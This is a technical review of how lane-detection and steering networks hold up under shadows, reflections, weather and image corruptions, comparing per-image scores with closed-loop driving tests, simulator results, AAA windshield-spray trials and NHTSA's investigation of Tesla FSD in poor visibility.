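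Small differences in the table are less reliable because it mixes two kinds of average. For LaneFormer and CLRNet, the average with illusions is the plain mean of the four groups. For the five older detectors, it is close to a mean weighted by the number of images, and reflections make up 47% of the images with illusions. If the groups are weighted equally for every detector, GANet trails CLRNet with illusions by 1.9 F1 points instead of 5.3, and the average loss across all seven detectors falls to 4.9 points of accuracy and 9.3 of F1.

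### Shadows against reflections

Zhang, Liu and colleagues name shadows as the most disruptive group. Shadows do reduce average accuracy the most, but reflections cause the largest average F1 loss across the detectors. The last column gives the accuracy losses that Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured for LaneATT on real photographs.

| Group | Accuracy loss, simulated | F1 loss, simulated | Accuracy loss, real |
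|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Traffic obstruction | 3.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Shadow | 7.2 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Reflection | 6.9 | 13.4 | 12.8 |

Reflections hurt five of the seven detectors more than shadows did, by either score. Shadows caused the largest average drop in accuracy only because of BezierLaneNet, which lost 9.5 points to shadows and 5.9 to reflections. The differences are small, so it is safer to treat the two groups as about equally harmful. Both are clearly more harmful than cracks and tire marks.

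To collect the real photographs, the team repeatedly drove a car with a fixed camera along highways and city routes in different weather and at different times of day. They selected 1,400 frames that showed the 14 types, along with matching normal frames, and tested a LaneATT they had trained on TuSimple. Its score fell about two to three times as much as that of the LaneATT trained and tested in simulation, which fell 2.4 points on road damage and 6.6 on shadows.

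Hand-picked frames may show unusually strong illusions, and the two LaneATT networks differ in size as well as training. The paper reports only the losses, not the underlying scores. Still, the result gives some reassurance that the simulator does not exaggerate the problem.

### An average made up mostly of mild illusions

Detectors lose 2.51 points of accuracy on average at the lowest severity level and 19.07 at the highest. These figures do not fit an overall loss of 5.27 if all five levels count equally. Even if levels 2 to 4 were no harder than level 1, the mean would be:

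(4 × 2.51 + 19.07) / 5 = 5.82

The F1 loss is 6.94 at the lowest level and 33.89 at the highest. If each level's loss is at least as large as level 1's, the average over five equally weighted levels is at least 12.33, also above the published 10.49. The difference is probably because mild images dominate the test set. Under the same assumption, level 5 can have at most 13% of the weight.

The average loss therefore mostly reflects weak illusions. A strong one causes more than three times as much loss, so a manufacturer would need the results for each level to judge the risk on a road with, say, a long railing on its sunny side. Neither the average loss nor the loss at the highest level shows how often drivers meet such illusions, because the team chose the number of images at each level.

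### From real training images to simulated roads

Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the gap between their simulated images and real ones as comparatively small. The evidence for this is good in one direction, when a network trained on simulated images is tested on real ones. A LaneATT model trained only on simulated images scored an F1 of 91.6 on TuSimple's real test images, compared with 96.8 for one trained on TuSimple. On CULane the scores were 69.3 and 76.7. Adding 100 real images to the training set closed about half the gap or more.

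The scores fall steeply in the other direction. The table shows scores for LaneATT trained on three real datasets, including LLAMAS, another set of labelled road images.

| Real training data | F1 on its own test set | F1 on LanEvil++ | F1 on LanEvil++ after further training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.8 | 48.3 | 62.9 |
| CULane | 76.7 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| LLAMAS | 93.7 | 58.3 | 67.0 |

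A small gap is unlikely to explain falls of 21 to 48 points. But the computer graphics can't explain the whole fall, because LanEvil++ is hard even for detectors trained on its own images. A smaller LaneATT trained that way scored 53.8 on the original scenes and 43.0 on those with illusions, so the TuSimple-trained network's 48.3 is about what one would expect from a network trained on the simulator's images. The scenes include T-junctions, hills and sharp turns, which are rare or absent on TuSimple's highways.

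Further training on simulated images raised the scores by 9 to 15 points. That gain is probably a better estimate of the gap, though some of it may come from more training data. The scoring rule for CULane may also have changed, since LanEvil's labels use TuSimple's format and CULane scoring normally counts overlapping strips.

The team also asked 100 people to rate how natural 300 images looked. Simulated images averaged 3.89 out of 5 and real ones 3.98. These similar ratings are only weak evidence that detectors would respond to both kinds of image in the same way, because detectors can react to differences in texture that people overlook.

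### Two illusions in one scene

In Quebec, snow and darkness together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran a small pilot on combined illusions, with 100 images for each of the six possible pairs of illusion groups. GANet lost 8.3 to 9.4 points of accuracy, averaging 8.9, compared with an average of 7.5 for single illusions. The researchers conclude that combinations make detection moderately harder.

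In five of the six pairs, however, the combined loss was smaller than the loss from the more harmful group alone. GANet, for example, lost 9.6 points to shadows alone and 10.0 to reflections alone in the main test, but only 9.2 to both together. The exception was road damage with traffic, where the combined loss of 8.6 points was close to the sum of the separate losses, 8.2.

Adding a reflection to a shadow is unlikely to help a detector. The pilot probably used different scenes or milder illusions, since GANet's accuracy on the pilot's original images was 81% to 83%, compared with 88% in the main test. The pilot has no single-illusion results for the same scenes, so it can't show how illusions combine.

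### Driving models that answer questions

LanEvil++ also tests four vision-language models built for driving, which answer questions about short video clips. ChatGPT grades each answer by how well its meaning matches a reference answer. Illusions lowered this grade by only 2.0 points on average, and by 9.1 at the highest severity. Traffic obstruction lowered it the most, and shadows lowered it the least, by 0.6 points.

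A model may lose only a few points because it handles the illusion correctly, or because its answers hardly depend on the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions and found that they often scored about as well with no image as with a clear one. Many answers were easy to guess. In one widely used set of questions about the car's next movement, "going straight" was correct 78.6% of the time. LanEvil++ would need a similar test without images before its 2-point loss could count as evidence of robustness.

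### Simulated cars and small robots

Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran OpenPilot in eight of their simulated scenes, two from each group, and repeated each scene five times. The car started 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. In the road damage scenes this happened in 92.31% of frames, and in one scene with tire marks the car hit a wall.

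The team gives no matching percentage for OpenPilot without illusions, so it is unclear how much of the 92% the road damage caused. The threshold is also strict, since a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres of room on each side and can move 0.285 metres without leaving the lane.

LMDrive, a vision-language system that drives the simulated car itself, had a failure rate of 77.5% with illusions, against a baseline of 11.25% without them, again from eight scenes with five runs each. The baseline can't be a simple count of 40 runs, since 11.25% of 40 is 4.5, but the difference is large. In the 2024 tests, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped the car in six of eight scenes.

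The robot trials are easier to interpret. The team rebuilt four routes on a tabletop model of a road, cast shadows with adjustable lamps and imitated road damage with textured patches. Each robot made ten runs per route with illusions and ten without, and a run counted as a success if the robot finished without a collision. JetBot, a two-wheeled robot steered by LaneATT, completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. LIMO, a four-wheeled robot that used vision-language models, completed 23 of 40 runs without illusions and 4 of 40 with them.

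Chance can't plausibly explain drops of that size, but JetBot's simple controller may have made its drop larger. The controller chose a new command only every half second and drove straight only if the detected lane centre lay in the middle fifth of the image, so a small detection error near the edge of that zone could trigger a turn. LIMO failed in 17 of its 40 runs even without illusions.

There is little evidence from full-sized cars. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw an unreleased car steer noticeably off course among shadows, but they could not give details because of a confidentiality agreement. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) reports that three detectors mistook bright strips inside shadows for lane lines, and that a real car with a commercial driver-assistance device left its lane. The researchers had arranged those shadows deliberately, so the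 result doesn't show how often ordinary shadows would have the same effect.

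## Whether image errors become lane departures

An error on one image moves the car only by changing the steering, and the camera then takes its next image from the car's new position. The network may detect from that image that the car is off centre and steer back, or the image may be unlike any in the training data and lead to a worse steering command than the last.

### How a closed loop shrinks or enlarges an error

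Take a car on a straight road, steered by a network that outputs a curvature, as DAVE-2 does with 1/r. A simple model of its output is:

curvature = e − a × y

Here y is the car's lateral deviation in metres, e is a constant error that the image causes, and a is how strongly the network steers back for each metre of deviation. The car settles where the curvature is zero, at y = e/a. A real network must also react to the car's heading, which stops the car from weaving but doesn't change where it settles.

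With a = 0.005, an error e of 0.001 leaves the car 0.2 metres off centre. If fog weakens the network's response to a fifth of its normal strength, the same error leaves the car one metre off centre. If the output stops depending on the car's position, a is zero, and even a tiny error eventually takes the car out of its lane. Images recorded from the middle of the lane can be used to measure e but not a, because the car's offset y is close to zero in all of them.

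Brief errors do little harm. At 30 metres a second, a curvature error of 0.001 per metre that lasts a tenth of a second moves the car sideways by less than half a centimetre. It also turns the car by 0.17°, which the network can correct in the following frames.

Feedback does not remove every error, though. If a lane detector places both lines 0.3 metres too far to the left, the controller drives the car 0.3 metres left of centre and keeps it there, because the car looks centred between the detected lines. Many predictions on Quebec's snowy roads had this kind of error, in which the predicted lines have the right shape but are in the wrong place.

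The network's steering response can also change with the car's position. A network trained on thousands of views from near the lane centre may steer back reliably from 0.2 metres away but not from one metre, so the car may not recover from an error that pushes it beyond the familiar range. DAVE-2's training data included side-camera images to widen that range.

### 270 simulated drives

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop results for each of three steering networks from a public Udacity competition, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. All three had learned from real driving, and the competition's test images show only sunny weather.

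The team described a drive by 32 properties, such as the weather (including rain, snow and fog), the road's shape and the car's speed. They generated 90 scenarios that together cover every pair of property values. In the open-loop test, each network processed a fixed sequence of simulated images, and the team averaged the size of its steering errors. In the closed-loop test, the network steered a car through the same scenario in PreScan, a commercial simulator, and the team recorded the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. The table shows the combined results for the three networks.

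| Greatest distance from lane centre | Average error below 2.5° | Average error 2.5° or more | All drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than about 1 m | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| About 1 m or more | 150 | 74 | 224 |
| All drives | 194 | 76 | 270 |

Of the 76 drives with large errors, 74 ended in a safety violation, although the paper's summary says large errors "always" led to one. The two exceptions were barely over the error limit and on short roads. The finding is also weaker than it looks, because 83% of all drives ended in a violation. At that rate, about 63 of the 76 would have done so even if large errors and violations were unrelated.

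A network with low error on individual images can still leave the lane. Two thirds of the violations happened in drives with an average error below the limit, and a network that passed the open-loop test still left the lane in 77% of cases. In one scenario, the error stayed below 1° on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

Part of the disagreement may come from the 2.5° limit. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it by assuming that a car travels at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, or 22.5 metres, and ends up one metre off its intended line. This matches a car that drives straight at 2.5° to the lane, but a steering error keeps turning the car. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.65-metre wheelbase are 2.5° off, the car is about four metres from its intended line after 22.5 metres. An error of 1° takes it 1.7 metres away. Some errors that counted as small could therefore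 have caused a departure without building up. The team reports that halving the limit does not change the overall conclusion.

An average of absolute errors also discards their direction. Errors of 1° that are all to the left add up, but they get the same score as 1° errors that alternate between left and right and nearly cancel.

Another likely cause of the very high failure rate is that the networks had learned from real photographs but drove in simulated images. This made little difference to the open-loop error of Autumn and Komanda. Chauffeur's error differed by more than 2.5° in a third of the 92 pairs of real and simulated sequences, and in those cases it was always larger on the simulated images. So the 83% is not an estimate of how often such networks would leave their lane on a real road.

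Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which offline tests could replace closed-loop tests, which are much slower. A single scenario took up to half an hour to simulate, and the whole study needed about 350 hours. They searched for rules such as "on straight roads with a paved surface beside them, the two tests agree". The best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time, and the rules differed for each network.

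They make one exception, for systems that only warn the driver. A lane departure warning doesn't steer, so its errors can't change the next image, and an open-loop test should be enough. The same lane detector may therefore need testing only on recorded images if it is used for warnings, but in closed-loop driving if it is used for steering.

### The last three seconds before a failure

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella disputed the explanation that small errors accumulate unseen. They repeated the first version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which used 50 scenarios and two of the networks.

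One of their objections is that an average over a whole drive hides a short burst of large errors. Suppose a drive lasts 60 seconds, with an error of 0.5° for the first 57 seconds and 10° for the last three. The average is just under 1°, well below the limit, although the network failed at the end. Their other main objection is that the labelled images came from a simulated autopilot that stays in its lane. As the network's car drifts, its camera records different images from those in the open-loop test.

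Stocco and colleagues used a small radio-controlled car called Donkey Car, which travels at about 5 km/h, on an 11-metre indoor track, and a simulated copy of both. They trained Autumn and Chauffeur once each for the physical and simulated settings, then tested them with 18 image corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich. The car left the road in all 72 laps. For each of the 63 frames in the three seconds before a failure, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and treated its steering angle as correct. Large steering errors, measured against that angle, preceded most failures for both the physical and simulated cars. Laps without corruption produced few false alarms, but there were only four such laps.

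The errors that precede a departure are often visible in the right frames, but the team found those frames by first letting the car drive off the road. The method can help explain a failure after a closed-loop test, but it can't replace the test. It also doesn't establish cause and effect, because a car already half out of its lane produces strange views, and the large errors may result from the drift as much as cause it.

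The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they measured errors on different views. Ul Haq and colleagues used views from a well-driven car, where the error corresponds to e in the simple model. Stocco and colleagues used views from a car in trouble, where a network that responds weakly to being off centre makes large errors. A network can do well on the first set of views and badly on the second. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier comparison of virtual and physical tests, also considers average prediction error a poor guide to driving, because nobody can trace how individual small errors lead to a failure.

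### Lateral deviation as a score for lane detectors

A lane detector doesn't steer, so testing it in a closed loop requires a controller. Sato and Chen connected four detectors to the controller from OpenPilot and defined a score in metres, the end-to-end lateral deviation:

E2E-LD = max |L_t − C_t| for all t up to T_E

L_t is the car's sideways position at time t, C_t is the position of the lane centre at the same point, and T_E is the length of the test, set to 20 frames, or one second. After each frame, a simple model of the car calculates its new position from the controller's steering angle. A program then warps the next recorded frame to match that position, as in NVIDIA's simulator for DAVE-2. This avoids the need for a full simulator and keeps the images nearly photographic.

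The test used 100 one-second clips of real driving at more than 30 miles an hour. To make hard scenes, Sato and Chen digitally added a patch 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long to the road surface. Unlike snow or fog, the patch is a deliberate attack, with a pattern computed to shift the detected lines to one side.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Deviation, ordinary | Accuracy, attack | Deviation, attack |
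|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |

For each detector, the correlation between accuracy and deviation across the ordinary scenes was between −0.57 and −0.65. The car therefore tended to stay closer to the centre in scenes where the detector was more accurate, as expected if the accuracy score is useful. Sato and Chen interpret the negative values as a failure of the score and suggest that recent gains in accuracy may have made driving worse, but a negative correlation doesn't support that interpretation.

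There is no evidence of a reversed sign in the calculation that could make their reading correct. The formula takes an absolute value, and the tables list deviation in metres. Sato and Chen, in *Supplementary Materials*, also report positive correlations between deviation and two measures of distance error. Large values of those measures are bad, so the correlations should be positive if a large deviation means poor driving.

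In ordinary scenes, accuracy correlated fairly well with deviation, averaging about 0.60 in absolute value, against 0.41 and 0.36 for the two distance errors. A correlation of 0.60 leaves nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained. Because Sato and Chen calculated it across scenes for one detector at a time, it can't show whether progress from one detector to the next made driving better or worse.

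The ranking of the detectors is better evidence for their case. In ordinary scenes PolyLaneNet, a curve-fitting network, was 15 points less accurate than SCNN, but the car drove equally well with either. Under attack, PolyLaneNet kept the car closest to the centre, although it ranked third of the four in accuracy and last in F1. Its lines tended to stay parallel to the real ones, while the attack bent SCNN's. Accuracy doesn't measure that difference, because a point 21 pixels off counts the same as one 200 pixels off. It also gives distant points as much weight as near ones, which matter most for steering.

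The ranking changed, however, when Sato and Chen trained all four detectors further on 100 more scenes from the same collection of recordings and repeated the test. They write that PolyLaneNet remained the most robust under attack, but their table lists a deviation of 0.54 metres for PolyLaneNet and 0.52 for SCNN, which also had the highest accuracy. After this training, ranking the detectors by accuracy under attack gives the same order as ranking them by deviation, except that the last two are swapped. In ordinary scenes, all four had an accuracy of 92% or 93%, while their deviations ranged from 0.13 to 0.20 metres.

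The finding that the correlation is lost in hard scenes held up better. Under attack, the correlation between accuracy and deviation was between −0.27 and +0.08, and after further training it was between −0.09 and +0.14. None of the four values was distinguishable from zero, so knowing a detector's accuracy in an attacked scene would have helped a tester very little in predicting where the car went. It is unknown whether snow has the same effect. Snow doesn't push all the lines in one direction, but it produces the same mixture of bent, shifted and missing lines.

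A one-second test is also too short to detect a slow drift, though it can detect a sudden swerve. At 30 miles an hour the car covers 13 metres in that time, and an uncorrected curvature error of 0.001 per metre moves it only nine centimetres sideways.

### A cheaper score from a single frame

Closed-loop tests are too slow to run throughout training, so Sato and Chen also proposed a per-frame version:

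PSLD = (1/T_p) × max |L̃_t − C_t| for t from 1 to T_p

The detector's output steers the car for one step. The controller then follows the true lane centre for the remaining steps, so it needs no further images. L̃_t is the resulting position, and T_p is the number of steps (10 in the main comparison). A detection error that turns the car sharply gives a high value even if the controller later recovers.

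In ordinary scenes, the correlation between PSLD and the full closed-loop deviation averaged 0.59, no stronger than the correlation for accuracy. Under attack it was 0.95. That figure is probably too high, because PSLD was calculated from frames along the path that the attacked car had already taken. The starting position therefore included the car's earlier deviation, and obtaining those frames required the closed-loop simulation that PSLD is meant to avoid.

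### Later work on scores that predict driving

These comparisons are several years old, and the networks they tested are even older. Later work mostly confirms that errors against a recorded path are poor predictors, but also finds that an open-loop score can predict much better if it is based on the calculated consequences of an error.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares recent networks that plan a car's path through traffic. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. This is the expected direction, but with a p-value of 0.43, it could easily be due to chance. One planner, UniAD, had nearly the smallest path error but the second-worst driving score. Scores from the NAVSIM benchmark correlated much more strongly with closed-loop driving, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across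 eight planners. NAVSIM briefly simulates what would happen if the car followed each plan, and checks whether it would collide with something or leave the road.

Eight planners is a small sample, and NAVSIM covers city traffic, where other road users cause most of the difficulty. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that even the benchmark's second version, which adds views rendered in advance near the human driver's path, never gives a network images that result from its own plan. Such a score can detect a plan that leads off the road, but not a network's failure to steer back.

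*LSM* (2024) introduces a safety score for lane detectors that combines how far ahead the detector finds the lane, how far sideways it misplaces it, and how dangerous the mistake would be in that situation. The score agreed with the usual measures in most scenarios, but in some the usual measures were misleading. This is milder criticism of those measures than Sato and Chen's, and it fits their results for ordinary scenes. *EPSM* (2025) changes the sideways part to a plain average over near and far points. That may be a step back, because Sato and Chen's supplement found that errors at distant points, which are the largest but matter least for steering, can dominate such averages.

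Corruption can also cause failures other than leaving the lane. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), the DiffusionDrive planner's overall NAVSIM score fell from 88.0 to 78.1 under the strongest level of Gaussian noise, but its score for staying on the drivable area fell only from 96.1 to 94.8. Most of the loss came from collisions and near-collisions. In the closed-loop tests of *Safe2Drive* (2026), the lane discipline of SimLingo, a camera-only driving model, got worse on stormy nights. A model with radar and lidar did not show the same decline, though it had other problems in bad weather. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the sensors made the difference.

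### DAVE-2 on ten roads in two simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues used their PerturbationDrive library to run the largest closed-loop test of image corruptions on a lane-following network. Earlier closed-loop work had covered deliberate attacks or a few corruptions, and Zhang and colleagues tested OpenPilot with environmental illusions in only eight scenes.

The tests used a version of DAVE-2 that outputs both steering and throttle. One network was trained on human driving in the Udacity simulator and another on human driving in the Donkey Car simulator. Each network then drove ten roads, from straight to very winding, with each image change at five intensities, for a total of 50 runs per change in each simulator. A run succeeded if the car reached the end within 200 seconds without leaving its lane. Both networks completed every road on unchanged images. The table shows a selection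 of the results.

| Image change | Success, Udacity | Lane departures | Success, Donkey Car | Lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Snow | 30% | 35 | 96% | 2 |
| Fog | 54% | 23 | 90% | 5 |
| Frosted glass | 70% | 15 | 94% | 3 |
| Contrast | 90% | 4 | 52% | 17 |
| Stronger colours | 68% | 11 | 46% | 0 |
| JPEG compression | 66% | 1 | 98% | 1 |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 2 | 98% | 0 |
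| Motion blur | 84% | 0 | 94% | 3 |
| Defocus blur | 96% | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The network had a perfect clean score in closed-loop testing, but it left its lane in 35 of 50 runs with snow in the Udacity simulator. Closed-loop testing thus removes one weakness of the clean score, but the score still depends on the test conditions.

Some runs failed because the car drove too slowly to finish in time, not because it left its lane. This happened in all 27 failures with stronger colours in Donkey Car, all the failures with motion blur in Udacity, and nearly all those with JPEG compression. Slowing down in poor visibility is a much better mistake than swerving, but the success rate counts both equally.

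The corruptions could also make the car drive faster. With Poisson noise, which resembles the grain of a dim photograph, the network completed all 50 runs in Udacity in an average of 50 seconds instead of 97. The roads were the same, so the car must have driven almost twice as fast. Successful runs in snow averaged only 33 seconds. That may be partly because the network finished only the shorter roads, but higher speed probably contributed to the departures. A test of steering alone, at a fixed speed, would not have shown the change in speed.

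A successful run wasn't necessarily smooth either. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured jitter, the rate at which the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to the lane's width. In successful runs in the Udacity simulator, jitter was 2.8% on unchanged images and 44.8% with Gaussian noise. The control loop mostly kept the car in its lane despite the noise, but the car weaved from side to side.

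The researchers also applied the changes to recorded images for SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark dots over the image, lowered its average overlap with the correct labels from 0.66 to 0.41, one of the two worst results. With the same noise, DAVE-2 succeeded in at least 96% of runs in both simulators. Snow lowered SegFormer's overlap by only 0.02. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison of open and closed loops, but the results show that the corruptions most harmful to one network need not be the most harmful to another.

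### Why the two simulators disagree

Across all the image changes, the network succeeded in 74% of runs in Udacity and 85% in Donkey Car. The correlation between the two sets of success rates is only about 0.35, so how harmful an image change was in one simulator was a poor predictor of how harmful it was in the other.

Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the cars move. In Udacity, the wheels push the car forward by friction, so it can slide or overshoot. Donkey Car calculates the new position directly from the steering and throttle, which makes the car easier to control. This is a good explanation for why Udacity is harder overall, and why a network that speeds up in snow would have trouble staying in its lane there.

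Handling alone doesn't explain why contrast changes and stronger colours did much more harm in Donkey Car. If it did, the car that is easier to control should do better with every image change. The two simulators also draw roads and grass differently, so the same filter can erase an edge in one and leave it visible in the other. Each simulator also had its own network, trained only on that simulator's images. Chance differences between training runs, like those D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers, may be larger in a lane-following network, because a single bad turn ends a drive. Training several networks in each simulator would show how much of the disagreement comes from the simulators.

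### Weather from the simulator itself

In a separate test, the team used the Udacity simulator's built-in weather effects, such as falling rain and a darker sky, instead of filters on the camera image. A newly trained DAVE-2 drove a harder set of roads, chosen so that it would fail on some even in normal conditions. The figures here are for the network before any training on altered images.

| Simulated weather | Success rate | Failed roads |
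|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 5 |
| Dawn | 57% | 6 |
| Rain | 42% | 8 |
| Snow | 35% | 9 |
| Moonlight | 21% | 11 |
| Starlight | 21% | 11 |
| Fog | 14% | 12 |
| Dark and overcast | 5% | 7 |

The 5% failure rate for the darkest setting is probably a misprint, because no whole number of failures on 14 or 15 roads gives 5%. The paper mentions 15 roads, but the percentages in the other rows fit 14. Seven failures on 14 roads would give 50%, which may be the intended figure. If so, the darkest setting was easier than moonlight or starlight, and fog was the hardest condition.

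With so few roads, the smaller differences mean little. The network managed three fewer roads in rain than in normal weather, which could be chance. In fog it failed on at least seven roads that it had managed in normal weather, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The network did better in fog than in snow when the weather came from filters, succeeding in 54% of runs in fog and 30% in snow. With the simulator's own weather, it did better in snow, where it kept more than half of its normal success rate, compared with less than a quarter in fog. Both tests used Udacity and the same network design, but the roads, training data and weather differed. The filters cover a range of five intensities, while the simulator has one kind of snow and one kind of fog. A statement such as "DAVE-2 copes better with fog than with snow" is therefore unclear, even for a single simulator, unless the tester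 describes how they made the fog.

### Failures that only one simulator shows

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, avoided one weakness of the PerturbationDrive comparison by training each network on images from all the simulators they used. They show the same DAVE-2 network driving in sunny weather in Udacity, Donkey Car and BeamNG, on a 70-metre road with the same three curves each time. The car stays in its lane in Udacity and leaves it in the other two.

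To measure how often failures in one simulator also occur in others, researchers used a search program to find roads on which DAVE-2 and two newer lane-keeping networks fail. The program combines and alters roads, keeping those on which the car strays furthest from the lane centre. The researchers then tested each failure five times in simulators that the search had not used, and counted it as valid only if it occurred every time. On average, 47% of the failures found in one simulator also occurred in both of the others. When the program searched two simulators at once for failures common to both, 70% also occurred in the third.

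The second figure is higher partly because those failures had already passed one check. If each additional simulator confirms about 70% of failures, two of them confirm about 49%, which is close to the 47% for a single-simulator search. Searching in two simulators mainly saves testers the time they would spend on failures that a second simulator would reject. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which proposed an earlier way to combine two simulators, varied only the road, not the weather, so there is no comparable figure for failures in snow or fog.

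Sorokin and colleagues treat a failure that occurs in all three simulators as a real defect of the network, and one that occurs in only some of them as a product of the simulator. The first assumption is reasonable, although three simulators with similarly simple graphics can share a flaw. The second is riskier for safety. Suppose the network fails in Udacity's snow because it drives too fast on wheels that can slip, as a real car's can. A rule that rejects every failure missing from Donkey Car would then discard the more realistic result.

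A single simulator is still good enough for some purposes. A tester can use it to compare two networks on the same roads under the same corruptions by repeating the runs, since the same test can give different results even in one simulator. A failure there is also worth investigating, whatever its cause. But the tester can't treat a 96% success rate in Donkey Car's snow, or a 30% rate in Udacity's, as an estimate of a car's success rate on a real road.

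Newer closed-loop benchmarks try to narrow this gap by reconstructing scenes from real driving recordings and rendering the camera view from wherever the network has driven. *LaWanle* uses this approach and leaves out benchmarks based on CARLA because networks can overfit to its game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes. The reconstructed views look more like photographs, but testers still have to add snow to scenes recorded on clear days.

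## Production cars in rain, fog and glare

Production cars have wipers, headlights and often radar, and a driver who is supposed to watch the road, but tests of a single network leave all of this out. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a US motoring organization, tested complete cars with advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) on a closed course while spraying water on their windshields. The cars crossed a lane marking in 69% of these runs, according to AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021).

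### Water on the windshield but not on the road

AAA tested four common SUVs. A pump in the cargo area fed a nozzle above the windshield, which sprayed the whole windshield. AAA's *Rained Out* explains that the water did not reach the pavement or the tires. The cars therefore kept their normal grip, so skidding can't explain the lane departures. The likely cause is the camera's poor view of the markings.

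Real rain also wets the road, which then reflects headlights and sky, and other vehicles throw up spray. These conditions may be harder for a camera than AAA's test. But AAA meant to simulate moderate to heavy rain, so the 69% figure shouldn't be applied to drizzle.

The 69% figure is a share of runs, not of driving time, and a single line crossing is enough to fail a run. If a run lasted 20 seconds and the chance of crossing a line were the same in every second, a chance of less than 6% per second would make 69% of runs fail. This is one reason not to compare the figure with CLRNet's loss of 12.7 F1 points in generated rain.

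The effect of the rain is the difference between 69% and the rate at which the same cars crossed a line with a dry windshield. If that rate were 20%, for example, the water would have added 49 percentage points. The dry rate may not have been zero, because AAA had found in earlier tests that such systems struggled to stay in a marked lane on curves and in moderate traffic.

The average can also hide large differences between cars. If all four made the same number of runs, three cars that failed 92% of the time and one that never failed would average 69%.

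AAA tested automatic emergency braking in the same spray, with a stopped vehicle in the lane ahead. The cars hit it in 17% of runs at 25 miles an hour and in 33% at 35. Braking had better percentages than lane keeping, but the tasks are too different to rank the two functions. Lane keeping could still plausibly suffer more, because a car that has radar can use it for braking but not for finding the lane. Radar can't detect lane markers, according to HowStuffWorks' *Car Safety Systems Don't Always 'See' in Bad Weather, AAA Says*.

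The engineers also stamped a concentrated mixture of insects, dirt and water onto the windshield, which made only minor differences compared with normal conditions. Lane keeping got no worse, and no car hit the stopped vehicle at either speed. This may be because specks so close to the lens are far out of focus, so each one slightly dims a wide area instead of hiding a stretch of lane line. Drops and streams of water, by contrast, bend the light and distort the whole view. AAA still advises drivers to keep the windshield clean, since a thicker layer could block the camera.

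Some driver-assistance systems warn the driver or switch themselves off in extreme conditions. None of the systems AAA tested did so, even though the cars left their lanes in most of the runs with water. A driver would have had to notice the problem from the car's movement.

The cars and their software are now several years old, so the 69% is not an estimate for a car bought in 2026.

### Nine crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance

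A US investigation of Tesla also centres on a missing warning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road-safety regulator, opened it on October 17, 2024. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. Companies must report certain crashes involving such systems to NHTSA, and four of Tesla's reports prompted the investigation. In each crash, the car had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on, and one of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of what reduced visibility.

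On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). The figures for that stage come from the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes with injuries | 1 | 2 |
| Reported injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected defect | Poor response to reduced visibility | Failure to detect degraded vision and warn the driver |

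NHTSA does not explain why the number of crashes with injuries rose while the number of injuries did not. It planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. The count was still nine in July, when the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions.

The last row of the table is the most important for understanding the case. In 2024 NHTSA asked broadly whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed the question to FSD's degradation detection system, the software meant to recognize when the cameras' view has become inadequate.

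### Warning the driver in time

FSD relies entirely on cameras. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance and introduced the degradation detection system through a software update. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

A late alert can be almost as bad as none. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a car travelling at 30 metres a second reaches a stopped vehicle less than two seconds after the vehicle comes into view. The system therefore has to warn the driver about the fog before it has trouble with a particular object.

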